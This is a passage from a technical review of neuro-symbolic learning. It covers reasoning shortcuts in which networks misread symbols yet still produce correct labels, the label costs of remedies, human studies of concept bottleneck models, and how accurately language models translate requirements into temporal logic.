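The balance changes if the rule can be reused, because several models can then share the work of writing it, much as they share the work of pretraining. Rules need updating when procedures change, and so do labels. Even a rule that takes no work to write has to be tested against real cases, with labels that don't come from the rule itself. The benchmarks leave out this labeling work whenever researchers generate the labels with the same rule they give the model.

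## Do the learned symbols mean what their names say?

Reasoning shortcuts, the wrong readings that still give correct labels, can be defined exactly. Write *s* for the true symbol values of an image, *φ* for the rule that turns a series of such values into a label, and *α* for the map from the true values to the ones the network reports. The network has learned a shortcut if

*φ*(*α*(*s*₁), …, *α*(*sₙ*)) = *φ*(*s*₁, …, *sₙ*)

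for every series in the training data, while *α*(*s*) differs from *s* for at least one kind of image. If the network reads every image correctly, *α* changes nothing. Both maps give the same labels and therefore the same training loss, so gradient descent does not favour the correct one.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of map in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and used it to count the shortcuts a rule allows.

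### Shortcuts in the driver rule

Swapping "tired" and "blocked" is one such map. In the worked example for *NeSyA*, exchanging their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 in the first image leaves the probability of "tired or blocked" at 0.86 and the probability that the series obeys the rule at 0.742.

There are many other shortcuts. If every kind of image appears in training in every position, the network only has to get "fast" and "tired or blocked" right to fit the labels. Three kinds of slow image satisfy "tired or blocked": tired only, blocked only, and both. The network can output any of the three for each kind, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities. The fast images also have 27 possibilities, so 27 × 27 = 729 maps fit every label, and 728 of them are shortcuts.

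The number would be far larger if the network read both images of a two-image series together. Such a series has 64 possible combinations of symbol values, of which 24 break the rule and 40 obey it. The network could then map each combination to any combination with the same label, which allows 24^24 × 40^40, or about 10^97, mappings. Reading one image at a time rules out nearly all of these mappings.

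A developer could go further and give the network only the driver's face for "tired", only the road for "blocked" and only the speedometer for "fast". That would remove all 728 shortcuts. A picture of a face contains no information about the road, so the network can't swap "tired" and "blocked", and any other misreading would change the label of some series. Researchers call this separation disentanglement. It is harder to arrange when one camera view shows everything at once.

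### How often trained networks find them

Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for the number of symbol mappings that fit the labels when a network reads all its inputs together. If *N* combinations of symbols lead to the same label, the network can map them among themselves in *N*^*N* ways, and the total is the product of these numbers over all the labels. The parity of three bits (whether an odd number of them are 1) has four combinations for each label, so 4^4 × 4^4 = 65,536 mappings fit. For adding two handwritten digits, the total is about 5 × 10^78.

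A count of possible shortcuts doesn't measure how likely training is to end in one. Marconato and colleagues therefore trained three systems on both tasks, with every combination in the training data, and kept 30 runs of each that fitted the labels almost perfectly. The systems were DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. On parity, every run had learned a shortcut, even though the network received the true bits as input and only had to pass them on. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs, 82.9% of the semantic-loss runs, and all of the Logic Tensor Networks runs had learned one.

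When each input went through the network separately, the share fell to zero for all three systems on both tasks. When the same network reads both digits, the label for two 4s must be 8, so the network has to read each 4 as a 4. Most researchers use this version of the addition task, which is why the digit experiments described earlier ended with correctly named digits.

The addition task also depends on a label that gives the sum. Marra and colleagues describe a weaker task with three images, in which training requires only that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 always meets this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0.

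Gaps in the training data can bring shortcuts back. Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. A network can then read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and still get every training sum of even digits right. Solving the equations for the sums gives six possible readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, or 36 combinations, only one of which is correct (the paper reports 49). The three systems' F1 scores, averaged over the classes, were between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits, although each digit went through the network separately.

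### Pedestrians read as red lights

The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a shortcut does no harm if a developer needs only the verdict and neither the rule nor the kind of data will change, but that it does harm when someone relies on the symbols themselves.

The standard illustration is a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes every decision correctly. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people, the ambulance could treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. A formal proof that the vehicle "always stops for pedestrians" would not prevent this, because it would apply only to the symbol named "pedestrian", which the network does not assign to actual pedestrians.

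This case is a thought experiment. The measured evidence comes from BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with labels for four actions, such as "stop" and "turn left", and for 21 symbols, such as "red light" and "road clear". Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on it with traffic rules built in. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

| Training | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
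| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Action labels and a penalty for using few symbol values | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Action labels and symbol labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Symbol labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |

When trained with action labels only, the network often collapsed many different scenes into a single combination of symbols that led to the right action. But not all of its symbol errors are shortcuts. Even with a full set of symbol labels, it scored only about 60% on symbols, partly because the annotations for left turns were poor, so the avoidable part of the error is closer to 21 points.

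Action predictions also became slightly less accurate once the symbols were more accurate. This is probably because the rules and annotations don't fully agree with the action labels, and a network can compensate for the mismatch if it is free to redefine its symbols, as in the earlier example of a driver rule that left out "tired".

According to the 2025 survey, it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real-world systems, but ordinary training produces them on many benchmarks.

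### Finding shortcuts before and after training

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations that appear in training, the loss and the information available to the network. A developer can know all of these in advance, and so can check a task for shortcuts before training. The survey describes rsbench, a 2024 library of test tasks that includes a counting program called countrss. Countrss writes the conditions on *α* as a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to estimate how many solutions the formula has. It assumes that the network reads each symbol separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

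*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* instead tests whether any shortcut exists at all. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two symbols that can be swapped, and uses a logic solver to check whether only the intended reading is possible. Checking for swaps alone would not be enough, because rules that allow no swap of two values may still allow a more complicated misreading.

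After training, the best check is to label some images and compare the labels with the network's outputs. A summary statistic called concept collapse measures how far a network has merged different true combinations into one. It would detect a network that classifies everything as 0, but it would not detect the swap in the driver rule, because that network still outputs eight different combinations for eight kinds of image.

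### Does the trouble come from assuming independence?

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), Emile van Krieken and colleagues argue that models cannot properly represent their uncertainty about a shortcut if they treat symbols as independent, as *NeSyA* does.

In the driver rule, suppose the labels show that "tired or blocked" is true, but not which symbol makes it true. If the symbols are treated as independent and have probabilities *t* and *b*, the phrase has probability *t* + *b* − *tb*. Setting both to 0.5 makes the phrase only 75% likely, so training raises these probabilities. The phrase's probability equals 1 only if (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*) = 0, so *t* or *b* must be exactly 1. The network therefore becomes certain of a symbol for which it has no evidence. Marconato and colleagues had noted in 2023 that DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, as they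 used them, could not express every mixture of readings that fit the labels.

Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice, and that even a DeepProbLog program can make two symbols dependent by giving them a common cause. They accept that the results hold for models that impose independence.

That concession applies to much of the temporal work, including *NeSyA* and product semantics, but not to *DeepDFA* when its network assigns probabilities to whole combinations. Dropping the independence assumption still leaves all 728 shortcuts. It allows a model's probabilities to reflect that it can't distinguish two symbols, but someone still has to supply the information that separates them.

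### Failed training can look like a shortcut

In *Time to Reason*, the largest temporal comparison, Andreoni and colleagues trained models on series with eight kinds of image and one label per series. With Gödel semantics, the model classified 86.2% of the series correctly but only 19.9% of the images, which looks like a shortcut. With product semantics, it classified 96.0% of the series and 89.2% of the images correctly.

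The Gödel model got almost 14% of the series wrong, so it had not learned a true shortcut, which would fit the labels as well as the correct reading does. Networks with no rule scored about as well, at 85% to 88%, mostly because one label was much more common than the other. The apparent success disappears in the tests on longer series, where the labels are more balanced. Each cell gives the share of images classified correctly, then the share of series.

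| Semantics | Eight kinds, 2 to 10 steps | Eight kinds, 20 steps | Eight kinds, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 89.2%; 96.0% | 95.8%; 95.3% | 95.6%; 94.7% |
| Gödel | 19.9%; 86.2% | 17.5%; 57.0% | 14.9%; 52.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 37.6%; 87.7% | 14.6%; 50.8% | 14.6%; 51.6% |

On the longer series, Gödel and Łukasiewicz semantics do little better than guessing on either measure. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this optimization failure to weak gradients and local optima (Gödel semantics corrects only one image per series). They do not test for shortcuts.

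The product results support this explanation. A shortcut that maps each kind of image to one definite set of symbols fits the labels under any of these semantics, because they all agree when every truth value is 0 or 1. Such shortcuts were therefore as available to the product model as to the Gödel model. Yet with the same series and labels, the product model's runs consistently ended with mostly correct names. The labels evidently contained enough information to learn mostly correct names, but the Gödel model's training did not make use of it.

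Some of the remaining errors could come from shortcuts. Direct product evaluation, *NeSyA* and the revised fuzzy automaton all named 92.7% of the images correctly on one set of rules with handwritten digits. The identical scores suggest that the data or the image reader limits accuracy, rather than the arithmetic. A breakdown by kind of image would show whether the errors are scattered or the networks regularly mistake one kind for another.

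Developers can often tell the two problems apart without labelling any images. If the training loss stays well above the level that a correct reading would give, the model has not finished learning, and a different semantics, a new random start or more training may help. If the loss is close to that level and the symbols are still wrong, none of these changes will reliably fix them. The confusion of the gem with the pickaxe, described earlier, is a temporal example of the second problem.

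### What the remedies cost in labels

The table applies the counting argument to a training set of 200 driving series, as many as in the *NeSyA* experiments, with 30 images each. It assumes that the network treats all images of the same kind alike and that training finds a reading that fits all the training data.

| What the developer adds | Extra labels | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 728 |
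| A requirement that the symbols suffice to reconstruct the image's content | 0 | 35 |
| A label on each series for "the driver is tired at some point" | 200 | 15 |
| The same, and a label for "the road is blocked at some point" | 400 | 0 |
| "Tired" and "blocked" labelled in one image of each of the six ambiguous kinds | 12 | 0 |
| Every symbol labelled in every image | 18,000 | 0 |

**Symbol labels on a few images.** By this count, 12 well-chosen labels can replace 18,000, but experiments are less encouraging. In the task with 16 pairs of digits, labelling the 4s and 9s is enough in theory, because the sums then determine every other digit. When Marconato and colleagues added these labels to the training, the score on the digits stayed below 1% for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and reached 21.5% with the semantic loss. Adding a penalty that spreads predictions over more digits raised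 the scores to 88.0%, 98.6% and 41.5%, respectively. The labels and sums already contained enough information, so this was another failure of optimization. The theoretical minimum is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a developer should buy.

Training on the labels before the rule, instead of on both together, may help, as pretraining on 16 labelled digits did for Wang and colleagues. The survey also describes a method that stores a few labelled examples of each symbol and compares new images with them. If the images of each symbol form clear clusters, the method removes as many shortcuts as full labelling does.

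In the worst case, a developer would also need labels for every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labels on the combinations it has seen and misread the rest. The driver task has eight combinations, but the 21 symbols of the driving scenes have about two million. Reading each symbol from a separate part of the input avoids the need to label every combination, because a label for one symbol then applies whatever the others are.

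Training on a second task at the same time helps if its rule treats the confused symbols differently. Marconato and colleagues trained on three pairs of digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3). With only the sums as labels, all three systems scored zero on the digits. With only the products, they scored between 38% and 78%. With both, they scored at least 98%. Using both requires two labels per pair, which is still little labeling work.

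It is hard to find a second task that is both natural and useful. In the driver table, the task "the driver is tired at some point" leaves 15 shortcuts, because the network can still misread the road whenever the driver is tired. If drivers are tired in half of all images, nearly every series of 30 images is labeled "yes", so the developer would need shorter series.

(The survey's own example shows how easily people misjudge this. It considers a training set with only two pairs, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, and concludes that sums and products together leave just the correct reading. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets all the sums and products right. A label for which digit is larger would rule that out.)

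**Reconstruction** uses a second network to redraw the image from the symbols and extra variables for style, such as handwriting. This needs no labels, and it penalizes a network that reads every digit as 0, because the second network could not tell from the symbols when to draw a 7. It does not prevent swaps between symbols, because they lose no information. For the driver rule, 35 shortcuts remain, including swapping "tired" and "blocked". On the 16 pairs of digits, reconstruction alone left all three systems at about 0%. An earlier short paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023), discussed the limits of both reconstruction and symbol labels.

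**Uncertainty estimates.** BEARS, a method the survey describes, tries to make the shortcuts visible without removing them. It uses an ensemble, a set of networks that all fit the labels but may have settled on different readings of the symbols. Suppose one network reads the driving images correctly and another swaps "tired" and "blocked". They agree on a tired driver on a blocked road but disagree on a tired driver on a clear road, where averaging their answers gives 0.5 for each symbol. The developer can use such disagreements to identify which symbols to distrust and which images are worth labelling.

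The method costs computing time but no labels. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

**Names from pretrained models.** A vision-language model can label the symbols in place of a person. Marra and colleagues warn that the new model may inherit the pretrained model's misunderstandings, and Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that such models can mispredict even basic concepts. The labels don't have to be very accurate to break a symmetry, though. Suppose exactly one of "tired" and "blocked" is true in each image, and the pretrained model picks the right one 80% of the time. A correct network would agree with it on about 80% of the images, and a network that swapped the two symbols would agree on about 20%, so a few dozen images would tell them apart. Training the symbols from scratch on the same labels would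 be riskier, since the network could learn the errors as well.

The need for symbol labels weakens the case for data efficiency but does not overturn it. Labeling symbols is the most direct way to correct their meanings. The rule was supposed to save this work, and it can still greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Measuring how good the symbols are also requires a labeled test set. A dozen images would expose a complete swap of "tired" and "blocked", but estimating grounding accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 400 randomly chosen images, or 1,200 symbol labels. That is six times the number of series labels in the whole training set.

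## Can people read and correct these models?

People may call a model interpretable because they can read its rules, because its explanations match what it computed, or because those explanations help someone make better decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a rule layer's trace is faithful only to what the model computes after it has produced the symbols, and even a fully faithful trace is of little use to someone who misunderstands it.

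### Automata that classify sequences

Some classifiers can be read in full because they have no perception network and their input is already a series of symbols. *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (Shvo, Li and colleagues, 2020) learned automata from records such as the system calls of Android malware, the moves of game players and the readings of household sensors. For each class, a solver searches for an automaton with at most five or ten states that makes few errors on the training series, and a penalty discourages moves between states. The automaton gives an answer after every symbol, so it can classify a series before the series ends.

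The table compares these small automata with an LSTM and with automata that Shvo and colleagues fitted to the training data without a size limit.

| Dataset | Small automata: accuracy, average states | LSTM: accuracy | Automata without a size limit: accuracy, average states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island (game) | 78%, 3.9 | 87% | 46%, 166.6 |
| StarCraft (game) | 43%, 8.8 | 44% | 38%, 170.4 |
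| ALFRED (simulated housework) | 99%, 5.1 | 99% | 94%, 26.8 |
| MIT-AR (home sensors) | 57%, 3.0 | 56% | 36%, 18.3 |
| BootCompleted (malware) | 59%, 9.7 | 65% | 69%, 321.3 |
| BatteryLow (malware) | 60%, 8.9 | 70% | 73%, 325.1 |

The small automata match the LSTM on three datasets and fall six to ten points behind on the other three, which have the longest series. On the malware data, the automata with more than 300 states are the most accurate of all, so keeping the automata small cost 10 and 13 points. On the other datasets the size limit improved accuracy, because the large automata had fitted noise. (On the home sensors, a model that ignores the order of events scored 66%, so that task says little about sequences.)

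Counting states also underestimates how much there is to read, because each class has its own automaton and the 11 StarCraft automata have about 400 moves between states in total. Even one small automaton can be hard to put into words. When Shvo and colleagues translated a four-state automaton into English, the translation included the phrase "repeat the following zero or more times".

Explanations of single cases are easier to follow. When an automaton rejects a series, an algorithm finds the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would make the automaton accept it. One malware automaton would have accepted a series if one "read" call had been removed. For the driver rule, such an explanation might be "the series would have obeyed the rule if the car had not been fast in image 13". Users can also add a requirement by combining the automaton with a second one, so that a series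 must satisfy both. Shvo and colleagues advise checking the new classifier against the data, because it may reject series that the old one classified correctly.

However, these explanations cover one automaton at a time. The final prediction combines the decisions of all the automata, so a change that makes one of them accept may still leave another class as the most probable. Shvo and colleagues left it to a separate study to test whether the explanations help users.

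### Temporal logic for measurements

*Neuro-symbolic Models for Interpretable Time Series Classification using Temporal Logic Description* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar classifier for numerical measurements. Each neuron stands for part of a temporal formula, and trainable weights determine how much each part and each time step counts. The classifier's average accuracy on 85 standard datasets was 84.7%, compared with 86.1% for the best of eight other methods. The 84.7% is probably too high, because Yan and colleagues used the test data to choose which version of the model to report.

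The formulas can produce sensible findings. In data from 67 mice with healing wounds, the heavily weighted parts of the formulas put the protein MMP.2 below 12.6 in the first stage of healing and above 17.8 in a later one. This agrees with earlier research on the protein.

Yan and colleagues had to simplify the formulas to make them readable. One formula, which separates beetles from flies, covers 532 time steps in three versions of the data. They removed a part with a weight of 0.0029, which left the accuracy unchanged. They then ignored the time steps with low weights and summarised the rest as a statement about two short intervals. They did not test how well that statement alone classifies the data, so its faithfulness is unknown. The word "always" is also misleading, because the model computes a weighted average over the time steps, and in the raw data a single step has 82% of the weight.

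### How well do people understand temporal rules?

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could interpret temporal rules, using 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a temporal rule for the robots on one team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

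Participants correctly judged whether a rule guaranteed a win 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so always answering yes would have scored about 50%. Participants were especially likely to approve rules that allowed a loss. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, and neither did formula length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

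The task was demanding because participants had to consider every plan that a rule allowed. Judging one series is easier. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed its data and found higher scores when people only had to say whether a series satisfied a formula, although many misunderstood operators such as "until". People may therefore be able to follow why a model rejected one driving series, yet miss an error in the rule itself, and the traffic lawyer who audits the driver rule has the harder task of finding such errors.

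*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) gives the user the easier task of labeling example series as acceptable or not. The system discards every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. If each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would be enough to pick one formula out of a million. The user would not have to read or write logic, but someone would still need to check the result on cases the examples missed.

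### Explaining how the network chose the symbols

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) extends explanations from the symbols down to the pixels. Each explanation is a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the same answer whatever happens to the rest of the image. One example task is to check a row of handwritten digits against a pattern in which the first digit makes no difference. A common explanation tool, applied to an end-to-end network for this task, highlighted the first digit anyway. Computing the guaranteed explanations takes time, and a faster version gives up the guarantee.

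The highlighted pixels show where the evidence is, but not why the network classifies it as a blocked road. A person still has to judge whether they show a barrier or something else that appeared near barriers in the training data.

### What one correction is worth

In the two-image driving example, the model gave a 25.8% probability that the series broke the rule. Suppose a user sees that the road in the first image is clear and sets "blocked" to false. The probability falls only to 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, because the driver was probably tired. Setting "fast" to true in the second image instead would raise it to 86%. A developer could use this calculation to show users which symbol to check first.

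Correcting a symbol can also make the verdict worse. For a tired driver on a clear road, the network that swaps "tired" and "blocked" outputs "not tired, blocked", which leads to the right verdict. If the user corrects only "blocked", the symbols become "not tired, not blocked", and the model outputs the wrong verdict that the car may go fast.

The standard evidence that corrections help comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), whose models have a layer of named concepts but no logical rules. One model uses ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. Replacing two of its predicted concepts with the true values reduced the typical error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. Another model, which had learned its concepts poorly because its training put too little weight on them, became slightly less accurate after correction.

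(The x-ray models also needed only about a quarter of the training images to match a standard network. But each image came with ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the total number of labels was almost three times as large.)

A program made these corrections without anyone looking at an x-ray. It copied the true values from the dataset, starting with the concepts that had helped most on other images. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from adding one concept to an image's description, but its program picks a concept that belongs to the correct class, so a user would have to know the answer already to do the same.

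### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept's value can contain information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network reports 0.91 for "blocked" when the driver is also tired and 0.97 when the driver is alert. A person reads both values as "blocked", but a trained final layer can learn to tell them apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

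Leakage makes an explanation unfaithful even if every concept looks accurate, because the prediction depends on something the user can't see. It can also make corrections harmful, because a user who replaces 0.91 with 1 removes the hidden signal. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that accuracy may then fall.

Researchers can detect leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels then no longer match the images, so a model that still classifies well must be using other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used such tests and found strong leakage in a "label-free" model, which takes its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labels. A developer can reduce leakage by passing on only true or false instead of a probability, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck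 Models* (2025) describes. A fixed rule also limits leakage, since no later layer can learn to decode the hidden signal.

### Experiments with human users

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such models as decision aids. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each participant classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and classified eight of the ten items correctly. The table shows how often participants were right.

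| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant, so most of the measured benefit could come from seeing the model's answer. Seeing the model's concepts had a clear advantage only when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

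About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, only just significantly better than with the answer alone. Those who did change concepts may have been more motivated, although leaving out the others made no difference for the emails. Participants mostly changed the values that needed changing. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. This left two thirds of the errors in place, whereas the x-ray simulation corrected every concept it selected.

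An earlier experiment also casts doubt on the simulated results. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a skin-disease model to 12 people with dermatology expertise and a blackjack model to 104 others. Seeing the concepts helped the blackjack players choose better moves, but being able to change them brought no significant further gain. The dermatology group made 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. About half of the changes seem to have been attempts to find out how the model worked. People's changes usually improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the model's final answers, apparently because the model weighted the concepts differently than people did.

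A written rule might avoid that mismatch, since users can see how each symbol affects the verdict. This is a hypothesis, because none of these experiments used a neural-symbolic sequence model, and studies in which people read or correct one are hard to find. The closest evidence on sequences is a 2023 experiment that Bogani and colleagues describe, in which concept-based explanations improved people's play in two games. Each group had only 15 participants, and they could not change the concepts.

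### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

The rival approach is to train an ordinary network and interpret it afterwards. Shvo and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav that extracts an automaton from a recurrent network. The method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher, which in this case is the trained network.

Suppose the network has learned the rule from the earlier example, which accepts a series with an even number of faults. The extraction would go roughly as follows:

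- The algorithm asks the network to classify short series. It accepts the empty series and rejects a single fault, so the automaton needs at least two states.
- The network accepts two faults, and steps without a fault never change its answer. The algorithm therefore proposes an automaton that switches between the two states at every fault.
- The algorithm looks for a series on which this automaton and the network disagree. If it finds one, it uses that series to work out which states are missing and proposes a larger automaton.

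Searching for disagreements is the difficult part, because there are infinitely many series and the network's internal state is a list of continuous numbers. Weiss and colleagues divide the possible internal states into a finite number of regions and compare the automaton with this simplified version of the network. If a disagreement comes from the simplification rather than the network, they divide the regions more finely. Finding no disagreement is good evidence that the automaton matches the network, but not proof.

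A faithful automaton must also reproduce the network's mistakes. If the network starts miscounting after 40 faults, the two-state automaton no longer matches it, and an accurate one needs dozens of states. The extra states can help a developer find errors, but they make the automaton harder to read. The method also needs a small set of input symbols, so it does not apply directly to video.

### Circuit tracing in language models

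Language models are too complex to describe with a small automaton, so researchers instead trace circuits, the chains of internal steps behind a particular answer. One approach trains a replacement model that imitates the original but has parts that are easier to name. Researchers then graph how those parts influenced one another for a given prompt. For example, when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows a step for "Texas" before the answer "Austin". Researchers test the graph by suppressing a step in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

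These graphs are only partly faithful. When Anthropic researchers presented this version of the method in 2025, their largest replacement for a small language model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. They could add correction terms to make the two models agree exactly on a single prompt, but those terms have no explanation. With a larger model, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

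A rule layer explains the step from symbols to output far more reliably than circuit tracing does, but circuit tracing can examine computation that isn't written as rules. Marra and colleagues suggest using such methods to study the perception network inside a neural-symbolic model. For example, a developer could check whether the symbol "blocked" depends on a barrier or on the orange lights usually found beside it.

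## Do pretrained models make built-in rules unnecessary?

Pretrained models make built-in rules unnecessary only in part. A pretrained model can already replace much of the training and some of the rule-writing, and an ordinary program can run the rule. But the model can still write the wrong formula or misread an image, and the program then returns a wrong verdict without warning. It is hard to find an experiment that compares a current tool-using pretrained model with *NeSyA* or *DeepDFA* on the same series, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

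### The pipeline on a driving series

Suppose a developer has the driver rule only as a sentence in a manual and wants to check a series of images without training anything. The work goes as follows:

- A language model turns the sentence into a formula: "always, if tired or blocked, then next not fast".
- A parser reads the formula. If a bracket is missing or a symbol has no definition, the parser returns an error message and the language model tries again.
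- A vision-language model looks at each image and reports whether the driver is tired, the road is blocked and the car is going fast.
- A program converts the formula into the three-state automaton, runs it on the reported symbols, and returns the verdict.

The program gives an error message only for formulas it can't run, so it doesn't detect a valid formula that states the wrong rule. The three-state automaton matches the rule written with "weak next". If the language model instead writes the ordinary "next", which is false at the last step, the rule forbids any series from ending with a tired driver or a blocked road. In the two-image example, this lowers the probability that the series obeys the rule from 0.742 to 0.022, the probability that the automaton ends in "clear".

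*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) gives more extreme cases. "Always, next A" is false for every finite series, while "eventually, weak next A" is true for every one. A developer can catch such formulas by using a solver to check whether any series satisfies the formula and whether any series violates it. The faulty driver rule would pass both checks, so to catch it the developer needs a few example series with known verdicts, including one that ends with a tired driver.

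### When does a solver help?

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) was an early version of this pipeline for logic problems written in prose. It used four solvers and gave the language model each error message along with examples of common mistakes and their remedies. Across five sets of problems, it performed on average 39.2% better than asking the model directly and 18.4% better than asking it to reason step by step in words. Newer language models have long since replaced the ones it used.

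LINC, from the same year, deals with translation errors by voting. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the model translates each problem several times, and the system takes the solver's most frequent answer. If each translation leads to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if the model tends to make the same mistake every time, voting selects the wrong answer.

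He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since replaced, to compare the two ways of working. Zebra puzzles give a list of clues and ask who lives in which house. EntailmentBank asks whether a conclusion follows from facts stated in ordinary English.

| Task | Reasoning in words | Program for a solver |
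|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, all sizes | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| School arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% |

The solver helps most where the clues are explicit but the search is long. It hurts where the problem depends on facts missing from the text, because the model tends to leave them out of the program too. The last row probably exaggerates the harm, though, because the model saw no example program on EntailmentBank. On the Zebra puzzles, a single example raised the score for the same programming language from 28.9% to 58.8%.

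Error messages also helped less when the model had an example. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4o without an example got 49% right at the first attempt and 71% with up to ten attempts. With an example, it started at 73% and reached 78%. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) adds that mainly larger models make good use of a solver's error messages.

Running the driver rule on 30 images requires no search, because the automaton makes one move per image. A temporal rule like this therefore gains little from a powerful solver, and a few lines of code are enough to run it. The possible sources of error are the formula and the symbols.

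### Wrong formulas that run without errors

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents into linear temporal logic and collected five attempts at each. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83% of its formulas correct, and GPT-5-mini did worst, with 63%. Of the 137 faults they list, only two are syntax errors, which a parser would report. The most common, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement.

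One requirement allows a manual override except under two special conditions. GPT-5-mini wrote, in effect, "always, if automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the override is permitted at the next step". This formula doesn't limit what happens when one of the conditions holds, so a system that always permits the override satisfies it. Only 17% of all attempts at this requirement were correct. The same mistake with the driver rule would be writing that the car may go fast if the driver is alert and the road is clear.

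Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They started with random formulas, which a fixed grammar turned into English and language models then paraphrased. The models under test had to recover each formula, and a program checked whether their version was logically equivalent to the original. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68% of 5,900 descriptions and GPT-5.5 on 63%. Newer models have replaced both.

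These scores probably understate how well the models would do on a short rule. The formulas have up to 80 parts and nine levels of nested temporal operators. Accuracy falls as the automaton for the formula grows, and depends much less on the length of the English sentence. The test itself also had faults. Human reviewers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points.

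Bayat and colleagues also separated translation errors from errors in the later steps. They used instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions, so the model had to link phrases to places as well as get the logic right. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48% of the instructions into correct formulas. The software produced a robot controller for 97% of the correct formulas it supports, and every controller obeyed its formula, so nearly all the failures came from translation.

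A model forced to write valid formulas still often gets their meaning wrong. *LTLGuard* (2026) gave Mistral-7B, a small model, similar examples and a grammar that blocks invalid output. The share of valid formulas rose from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7% to 39%.

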